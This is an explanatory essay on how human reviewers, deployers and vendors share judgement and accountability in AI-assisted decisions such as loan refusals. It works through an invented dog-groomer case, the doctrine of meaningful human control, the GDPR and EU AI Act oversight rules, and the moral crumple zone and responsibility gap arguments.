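# Human judgement and accountability when people work as parts of AI-assisted decision systems

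## How people are built into AI-assisted decisions

When a bank refuses a loan, a hospital orders a scan or a firm drops someone from a shortlist, a computer model and several people have often contributed to the decision. An AI-assisted decision system consists of the model, the people who review or apply its output, and the rules and targets those people work under. The reviewer is the person who receives the output and approves, changes or applies it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that supplies it.

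In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, because most regulators think in those terms. They also call this definition misleading, since people affect these systems at many other points. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve the next step before the process can continue, from a human "on the loop", who watches the process run by itself and can intervene.

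### One loan file

The usual picture of an AI-assisted decision leaves out many of the people involved, as an invented case shows. A woman who runs a mobile dog-grooming business asks her bank for a $30,000 loan to replace her van. She went bankrupt four years ago because of a hospital bill. A clerk enters her income, debts and bankruptcy into a form that has a box for the date of a bankruptcy but none for its cause.

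Other people had influenced the decision on her application long before she applied. A labeller at the vendor had marked each old loan "repaid" or "defaulted", though some fit neither label. A borrower who missed five payments, renegotiated and eventually repaid the loan was marked "defaulted" because the labeller's instructions required it. A model builder then trained the scoring model on those labels and chose which facts about a borrower it would use. He left out the causes of bankruptcies because hardly any of the old files recorded them.

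The model estimates a 14% probability that the dog groomer will default. This is a prediction, and a threshold setter in the bank's credit-risk department chose the cut-off that turns it into a recommendation, which is a model output that names an action. She estimated that a loan like this earns the bank $3,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $22,000 if the borrower defaults, after the bank has sold the van. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 3,000 is more than *p* × 22,000, which means *p* must be below 3,000/25,000, or 12%. The loan desk therefore receives every score above 12% marked "refuse". If she had assumed that the van would sell for $5,000 more, the loss would have been $17,000 and the cut-off 15%, and the same 14% would have been marked "approve".

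The reviewer, a loan officer, opens the file at 2.52 pm. The system recommends refusal, but he may approve the loan anyway. That would be an override, and he would have to write a paragraph of reasons. He has thirty more files to close before five, which leaves about four minutes for each. His manager set that workload, and she also gets a monthly sheet showing each officer's overrides and how many of those loans went bad. He clicks "refuse", and a letter goes out under his name giving "credit history" as the reason.

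*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes between a practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker, who settles individual cases, and a strategic decision-maker, who sets values and long-term goals. It argues that people's expectations of the practical decision-maker do not match that person's actual power. In the groomer's case, whoever set the threshold did some of the strategic work, but she will see only the officer's name.

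### Four arrangements for the same decision

The step from "14%" to "refuse" is the subject of work by the economist Alex Albright. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and points out that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. She puts decision systems on a spectrum with four settings, from least to most reliant on algorithms. The bank could run the groomer's application under any of them:

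1. No algorithm: the officer reads the application and decides.
2. Prediction shown: he sees "14%", or perhaps "high risk", and works out for himself what follows from it.
3. Prediction with recommendation: he sees "14%" and "refuse", and the final decision is still his.
4. Binding rule: the software refuses every application above the cut-off, and the officer at most sends the letter.

Much research compares a person deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone. That comparison is of limited help when both are involved, as they are in lending. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about Albright's work, explains that a lender may recommend denial past some threshold, but an employee often makes the final call. The recommendation may affect the decision even if the employee knows the threshold and could apply it without help. Albright estimates that in Kentucky, where bail judges already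 had risk levels, new recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

McKay also points out that the mistake is plain if the officer approves the loan and the groomer defaults, but nobody at the bank will ever find out if he refuses a loan she would have repaid. The manager can therefore count mistaken approvals on the monthly sheet, but not mistaken refusals.

### Who decides and who has to explain

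Albright's settings differ in what the officer receives and what he may do with it. Who has to face the applicant is a separate question, which Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) took up in *From Tool to Agent* by interviewing 16 people in the United States who had used decision-support systems at work for at least three months. They were six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people in a group the study calls management, which ranged from two crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. The researchers chose the three fields for contrast. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and took place in person at the workplace, where the workers also demonstrated the system. In every case the researchers asked who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences, and they identified three roles for the AI.

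The doctors saw the software as an assistant. It flagged an anomaly on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor made the final decision and was accountable for it. The doctors wanted help checking the software's output. One radiologist wanted a warning whenever the thickness or angle of the scan's slices might make the output less reliable.

To the finance workers, the automated underwriting system was an arbiter. It approved or denied the loan, and the worker told the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer recalled a customer who had referred a friend in a very similar situation. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could only say that he didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance trouble or natural disasters. The managers thought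 the decisions failed to account for these circumstances, but the software gave them few ways to record that.

In the management group, the AI acted as the manager, in that the organisation expected people to follow its output and explain any departure from it. This group includes a scheduling system that assigns workers to stations. It also includes recruiting, where the director said that once the recommendation was up, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". People did not always comply. One crew member said that staff followed the system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they liked.

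Lee and colleagues call the bankers' predicament an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to the AI. At the invented loan desk, the software's role is somewhere between the ones they describe. Formally, it is the officer's assistant, because he can override it. The paragraph of reasons and the monthly sheet make it more like his manager. If the bank removed the override button, the software would become an arbiter without any change to the model.

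Sixteen interviews are enough to show that people work in these positions and, in some detail, what the work is like, but not how common each position is. All the arbiter cases come from finance, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the bankers' troubles might stem from the AI's role, from banking, or from both. The study includes no customers, no designers and none of the executives who decided how to deploy the systems. It relies on what workers believed about their own authority, and a banker may have had more authority than he knew. Its definition of AI includes rule-based software, so some of the systems may be much simpler than the term suggests.

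The deployer may also never have decided what it wanted the reviewer for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying accountability and adding friction to a fast process. An officer with four minutes per file adds some friction but probably can't correct many errors.

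### What the words mean on the groomer's file

Two officers might read the application differently. One might treat all bankruptcies alike, while the other thinks that a bankruptcy over a hospital bill reveals little about how someone runs a business. They differ in subjectivity, which is a person's own standpoint, interpretation and weighing of a case. Subjectivity is different from random error, such as when an officer refuses at five o'clock an application he would have approved at nine, and from bias, such as when he marks down everyone from one part of town.

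Discretion is the range of choices a person may make without breaking a rule. The loan officer has quite a lot, since he may approve any file if he writes down his reasons. Discretion can shrink in practice even when the rules stay the same. *Boolean Clashes*, a Communications of the ACM opinion article on recruiting, gives an example. Recruiters traditionally search with keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT, and they can see how each one affects the results. With AI-driven search, a recruiter who needs somebody in New York City for tax reasons may find candidates from Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top of the list, and can no longer find out why by changing the keywords.

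Agency is the power to form one's own judgement and have it affect the outcome. The sense of agency is the feeling of having that power, which can be mistaken. (Lee and colleagues instead use "agency" to mean the part a system plays in the work.) An officer can have wide discretion but very little agency if the system's recommendation to refuse has settled the matter in his mind before he reads the hospital bill. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this danger, in which an operator may stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement itself.

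The bank's log for the file records an officer's number, the time and the word "refused". The entry would be the same whether the officer read everything and agreed, clicked without reading, or disagreed but had no time to write the paragraph. Visibility of judgement is how far an outsider can tell afterwards what a particular person judged and why, and here it is almost zero. Ye (2026) writes about peer review and creative work in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, but his concern also applies here. He calls a judgement "unowned" when AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution will stand behind it, and he thinks rules about disclosing AI use are a limited remedy.

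Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The officer owes the groomer an explanation in the ordinary sense, but she can do little to him if it is a poor one, while his manager can do a lot. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability depends on exposure to consequences. It works on people because they value their time, rank and income, and anyone who takes part in such a structure has to be responsive to penalty. In the invented bank, this exposure is uneven. The manager questions the officer about his overrides every month, but nobody asks the threshold setter about the resale price of vans.

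"Responsibility" has three senses. Causal responsibility means having made a difference to the outcome. The person who set the threshold has it, because with a cut-off of 15% the recommendation would have been to approve, and the officer has it too, because he could have overridden the recommendation. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Legal responsibility means being liable, and if the refusal broke a lending law, the claim would most likely be against the bank, whatever any of its employees deserved. Philosophers commonly accept that a person can be causally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect, so it is doubtful that she is to blame.

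### Why blame needs both control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew, in some adequate sense, what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example that shows why control isn't enough. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John moved his finger freely, yet blaming him seems wrong, at least until we learn more. If John had known exactly what the button does but somebody had shoved him against it, he would also have an excuse, because he lacked control.

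This knowledge may cover up to four things: what one is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and what else one could do. The loan officer knows that he is refusing a loan. He may not know that the score counts a bankruptcy regardless of its cause, or that the groomer will lose her business without a van. If he believes that overrides are only for suspected clerical errors, he also doesn't know that he has an alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing of an alternative is necessary.

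Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault, and the same goes for an officer who skipped the training session on what the model leaves out. Some philosophers object that the officer is to blame for skipping the session only if he knew that this was wrong and what it might lead to. People seldom do wrong with that knowledge, so on this argument far fewer people deserve blame than we think. One reply is that it is enough to have the knowledge, even without thinking of it at the time. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy still seems blameworthy, and so perhaps does an officer who learnt in March that the model ignores causes and did not think of it in October.

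Many people take control to mean that one could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this with a famous kind of example, which can be adapted to the bank. Suppose the software would silently turn any approval above the cut-off back into a refusal. The officer doesn't know this, reads the file with care and refuses the loan for his own reasons. The groomer was never going to get the loan, yet the officer seems responsible for refusing her. Critics have disputed such examples ever since. *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records that some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control rather than as a separate condition.

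The groomer's file is difficult on either account because control and knowledge lie with different people. The threshold setter controls the cut-off but has never heard of the groomer. The model builder knows that the cause of the bankruptcy is missing but has no say in how the bank uses the score. The officer has the hospital bill in front of him, if he reads that far, but has four minutes to act on it.

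### Four views of the arrangement

People who study such systems draw four different conclusions from this.

One view is that a named person must make the decision and answer for it, since only people can bear moral responsibility. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* leans toward this view, and Schmitz and Bryson ask for clear lines of human accountability.

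A second argument is that oversight should pass from individuals to institutions, because the named person often takes the blame for a system he barely controlled (a "moral crumple zone") or nobody meets the conditions for blame (a "responsibility gap"). Green (2021) proposes this shift for governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

A third view, which *Boolean Clashes* illustrates with an example from recruiting, is that human judgement is still present but spread across labels, cut-offs and working habits, so anyone who inspects only the model or only the reviewer will miss it.

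The fourth is that people should keep discretion only where it improves decisions. Many reviewers may not meet that standard. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether the officer still forms his own judgement after seeing "refuse" on the screen, because putting his name on the letter is fair only if he does. Another is whether the recommendation informs him or mainly makes one answer safer to give than the other. It is also disputed whom customers and colleagues blame when a decision goes wrong, and whether the officer felt that the decision was his. The remaining questions are whether the bank could keep records good enough to show if an officer read the file or just clicked,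 and whether his overrides pick out the right applicants.

Even with all these questions answered, one disagreement would probably remain. If the overrides turned out to lose money, someone who judges discretion by its results would take the button away, while someone who thinks the groomer is owed a person who can hear about the hospital bill and act on it might keep the button and accept the losses.

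## The case for a named person who decides and answers

Suppose the dog groomer gets ten minutes with the loan officer before he clicks "refuse". She brings the hospital bill and four years of bank statements showing that she made every payment on time. The form has no box for any of this, but the officer can still consider it, because a person can notice facts that nobody chose in advance. This is where the case for a human decision-maker starts, and it holds even if the officer forecasts no better than the model. The model's 14% describes applicants who resemble the groomer in the ways the model builder chose to include, so someone still has to ask whether she differs from them in a way he left out.

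The officer can also give reasons and argue about them. If he tells her that her takings fell last year, she can answer that she closed for three months with a broken wrist, and he then has to change his mind or explain why the wrist makes no difference. A printed list of the factors that lowered her score may be useful, but she can't argue with it. If his reasons are bad, the bank can overrule him, retrain him or stop him making lending decisions. Schmitz and Bryson's point about exposure to consequences applies to him but can't apply to software, because the threat of such consequences can make him take more care over the next file, while the threat of withdrawal has no such effect on a model.

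Defenders of making a named person, rather than the bank as a whole, answer for a loan refusal can argue that an officer who knows he will have to explain the refusal has a reason to read the file first. When a vendor, a risk department and a loan desk share the decision, each can assume that another has read the file.

Making one person answer for so much that others did is less unfair than it may seem, because owing an explanation is different from deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends strict moral answerability, which a person owes regardless of fault because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper applies this to someone who sets the rules for an AI agent that then acts alone for long periods, but the idea carries over to the bank. The officer can owe the groomer an explanation without having done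 anything wrong. With four minutes per file, though, he had little opportunity to take precautions, while his manager, who set the workload, had a good deal.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to define the control such a person needs comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one. It argues that a person can be in the loop and affect what happens without having control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, has neither the information nor the options needed for control.

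Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger, yet stay indoors. She has an excuse because her decision-making doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from one mind to an arrangement of people, machines and rules, and derive two necessary conditions.

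They call one condition **tracking**, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would have happened if things had been different. They describe a classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but tracked the background rather than the animal. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the classifier relied on snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

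The other condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

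### Both conditions at the loan desk

Assume that the cause of a bankruptcy is a relevant reason. To track it, the bank's system would have to satisfy two conditionals:

1. If the groomer's bankruptcy had come from a hospital bill, the system would treat it as weak evidence against her.
2. If it had come from years of reckless borrowing, the system would treat it as strong evidence against her.

The model produces 14% in both cases, so the model alone doesn't track the reason. The whole system might, because it includes the officer, who could approve the loan in one case and refuse it in the other. If he would click "refuse" in both, he contributes nothing to tracking, even though he is present and has an override button.

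However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons the system has to track. They could be those of an operator, a designer or a policy-maker. The threshold setter wants the bank to avoid unprofitable loans, and the system tracks that reason very well, since the cut-off moves with the resale price of vans. The two philosophers accept this kind of result. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason. A system under meaningful control responds to somebody's reasons, but those reasons may be bad. In the bank's case, somebody would first have to establish that the hospital bill ought to matter, because the theory can't.

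The bank may fail the tracing condition more plainly. The model builder knows the causes of bankruptcies are missing but assumes loan officers will allow for this. The officer knows the groomer will hold the refusal against him but assumes the score already takes everything into account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. They conclude there is a responsibility gap because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

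The bank could close the gap by teaching the officer what the model leaves out, or by having the person who sets the threshold handle complaints. It could also keep the hard cases away from the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope safely with cyclists. Similarly, the bank could send every application that includes a bankruptcy to a separate desk with more time to review it.

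This theory supports putting a name on the letter, but it implies that a name alone does not give that person control, and that the person in control need not be the last one to act on the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with writers who think a human must always decide shortly before each attack, since control can be exercised earlier, in planning and design. A defender of the loan officer's role must therefore also argue that the groomer needs someone who can still change the outcome after hearing her, unlike the threshold setter, who made her choice long before the groomer applied.

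### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

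The EU's data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which the officer's click alone would put the groomer's refusal outside Article 22. Under their guidelines, finalised in 2018, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. Under that view, the applicant could not require an explanation of the score from either company, because the agency that calculated it would not count as having decided anything,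 and the lender can't explain it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rested decisively on the score, even if the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to make it. This is close to the tracking test, because the court looked past the person at the end of the process to what determined the result. If the groomer's bank were in the EU and its officers refused nearly every file marked "refuse", their power to override might not protect the bank. How much reliance counts as "strong" is still uncertain.

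The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act largely leaves "meaningful" undefined, though ministers may make regulations on what qualifies. It also gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions than Article 22 does, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

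Under California's privacy regulations, a business's decision counts as having human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The state's September 2026 law on AI-only firing decisions also concerns whether a person decided on a dismissal or merely passed on the system's decision.

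### What the AI Act requires of the overseer and the deployer

The GDPR is mostly concerned with whether a human took part. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, describes what the human must be able to do. It applies these rules to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and credit assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (roughly, the vendor) must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

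- Understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer would have to know that the model ignores the causes of bankruptcies.
- Remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output.
- Interpret the output correctly. The officer should know, for instance, that 14% is an estimate for a group of similar borrowers.
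- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

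*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. To the extent that they control the input data, deployers must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The missing box for the cause of a bankruptcy might be a problem under that rule. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The law firm Taylor Wessing also lists a duty to inform people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them.

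These duties do not bind deployers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Its preamble gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also weakened companies' general duty to train staff, from ensuring sufficient AI literacy to taking measures to support its development.

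### Which rules ask for more than a person in the room?

People who argue for a named, accountable decision-maker say that person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to tell when to change it, and time to review the case. The rules differ in how much of this they require.

| Rule | Power to change the outcome | Knowledge of the system | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in the regulators' guidelines | Only in the guidelines, as "competence" | No |
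| UK Act of 2025 | Arguably, as part of "meaningful" | Not stated | No |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | Not stated, though the person must review other information |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | Perhaps, as part of "necessary support" |

Somebody who is merely present would satisfy only the bare text of Article 22, and the regulators and the Court have both moved away from that reading. But no rule mentions time, which is a serious omission because too little time can make the other two useless. The loan officer has 128 minutes for 31 files. If reading a file properly and hearing from the applicant took twelve minutes, he would finish ten, and the bank would need about three times as many officers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count available time among the conditions of effective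 oversight. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

Reviewers can have just as little authority when a manager counts every override. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgement. He wants override rights that work in practice, and tests of whether reviewers can still detect a model's failures after they have used it for a while. He accepts that people should decide and asks institutions to make that possible. Green's objection goes further, because he doubts that people can do what oversight rules expect of them.

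### Can a law make reviewers aware of their own bias?

The AI Act's reference to automation bias shows how hard it is to turn the defenders' standard into an enforceable duty. Laux and Ruschemeier find several problems with the provision, which they believe is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but it controls only some of the causes. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload, the training and the working environment. If the provider put a warning on the loan officer's screen, he would still have only four minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide competent and well-supported overseers should also include awareness of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but a court would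 still have to agree.

Over-reliance on the machine is also hard to prove. One mistaken refusal isn't enough evidence, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the machine. Psychologists usually establish a bias with experiments and many observations. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the working conditions and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

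Even then, it may be unclear what an unbiased decision would have been. They discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target. The overseer may still judge the result fair, because interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to say whether she has deferred to the system or used her own judgement.

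Defenders can fairly answer some of these objections. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves point out that courts regularly decide what people intended or knew, and a regulator who finds that an officer closes a file every forty seconds hardly needs to establish what the officer was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the idea that a warning notice would satisfy the Act, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. They also suggest that the best measure might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, though they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

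A harder problem is that the Act contains a warning to overseers about trusting the machine too much, but none about trusting it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may be a deliberate choice to protect human autonomy, even if that allows some human error. A defender could support that choice because when an officer wrongly rejects a good recommendation, someone can at least explain why. But the choice also affects applicants. If the vendor designs its screens to make the officer suspicious of the score, he may approve the groomer's loan but also refuse the next applicant, whom the model had rated a good risk and who would have repaid.

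## The case that responsibility is misplaced or lost

Critics of the case for a named decision-maker doubt that organisations will give that person the authority, knowledge and time the role requires. They make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that the wrong person gets blamed. Somebody at the bank, perhaps the manager who set the workload, may well deserve blame for how it treated the dog groomer, but the groomer's complaint goes to the officer. The second is that nobody deserves the blame, because nobody involved had enough control and knowledge. If the first argument is right, an investigator could correct the mistake by finding the people who deserve the blame, which would be impossible if the second is right.

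### Blame for the nearest operator

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb blame in a similar way, but that they protect the technology at their own expense. Her two main cases are accidents in which the operators made real mistakes.

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out. Water from the backup system couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

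No indicator in the control room showed the operators that the valves were closed, and no instrument directly showed the level of cooling water. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core then melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press story on the nuclear regulator's report mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission found systemic problems and recommended better design for human operators, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points out that the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and the managers had chosen to keep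 the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needs to work, so it handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

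The stall warning made things worse. When the angle of attack reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the aircraft gave and the crew's training and response. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong,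 only the pilot can officially have failed.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. She accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, which makes them a harder case for her. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and inquiries had gone on for months before the press reported it. She infers that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a publicised accident, when the operator is the most visible person involved. Three accidents chosen to illustrate a concept can't show how common the problem is, and surveys and mock-jury experiments are better suited to that.

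Elish focuses on public perceptions, but the pattern can also appear in criminal cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because that software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame on almost any view, but she was the only person charged.

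A refused van loan is unlikely to make the news, but the bank has something like the autopilot's certificate. Its software counts as working if it displays a recommendation and gives the officer an override button. If the groomer complains, the bank can say that the software only made a recommendation and the officer made the decision.

### How an oversight rule can protect a bad tool

Ben Green's argument concerns a policy that governments choose, unlike the outcome Elish describes, which can happen without anyone intending it. Green examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with evidence that reviewers often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right.

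Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. Suppose an agency wants to use a risk score that critics call inaccurate or unfair. It promises that an official will review every score. This appears to answer the critics, so the agency buys the tool. If the official can't catch the errors, the promise has legitimised a tool that the agency might never have been able to defend on its merits. When the score later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. The people who chose the tool are then better protected than they would have been without an oversight rule.

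He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Before relying on its officers to pick out the applicants the model gets wrong, the bank would have to test whether they can do so with four minutes per file.

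*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with past industrial disasters and argues that many current AI safety methods, including tools that help users interpret a model's output, end up shifting responsibility to front-line developers or to the users themselves.

Green's argument depends on its claim about what reviewers can do. An agency whose reviewers caught most of the errors would not be using them as cover. The argument also assumes that identifiable officials bought the tool and deserve the blame, so it does not support the idea that no one is to blame.

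### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for that idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It can be set out like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it, and she has control only if she can predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules it has acquired from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
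3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for the harm it does by acting on those rules.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail. His argument fits machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the bank's model stopped learning when its training ended. But a version of premise 2 still applies to the bank's model, because nobody wrote the rule that turns the groomer's details into 14%, and the model builder may not be able to predict a new applicant's score without running the model.

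A common reply is that there is no gap, because the people who deploy such a machine know that it will sometimes do harm and accept that risk. A man who drives with worn brakes can't predict whom he will hit, but he is responsible when he hits someone. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp defend a reply of this kind in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023). They argue that the harm is either blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or the fault of people involved earlier, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

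This reply is consistent with premise 2 but contradicts premise 1. On this view, a person can be responsible for a harm without having predicted the particular behaviour that caused it, as long as she foresaw harm of that kind and chose to run the risk. The bank's threshold setter, for example, set the cut-off at 12% knowing that the bank would refuse every applicant who scored 14%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 86 out of every hundred of those applicants would have repaid. She couldn't have known that the groomer was one of the 86, but this hardly seems to excuse her if the policy was wrong.

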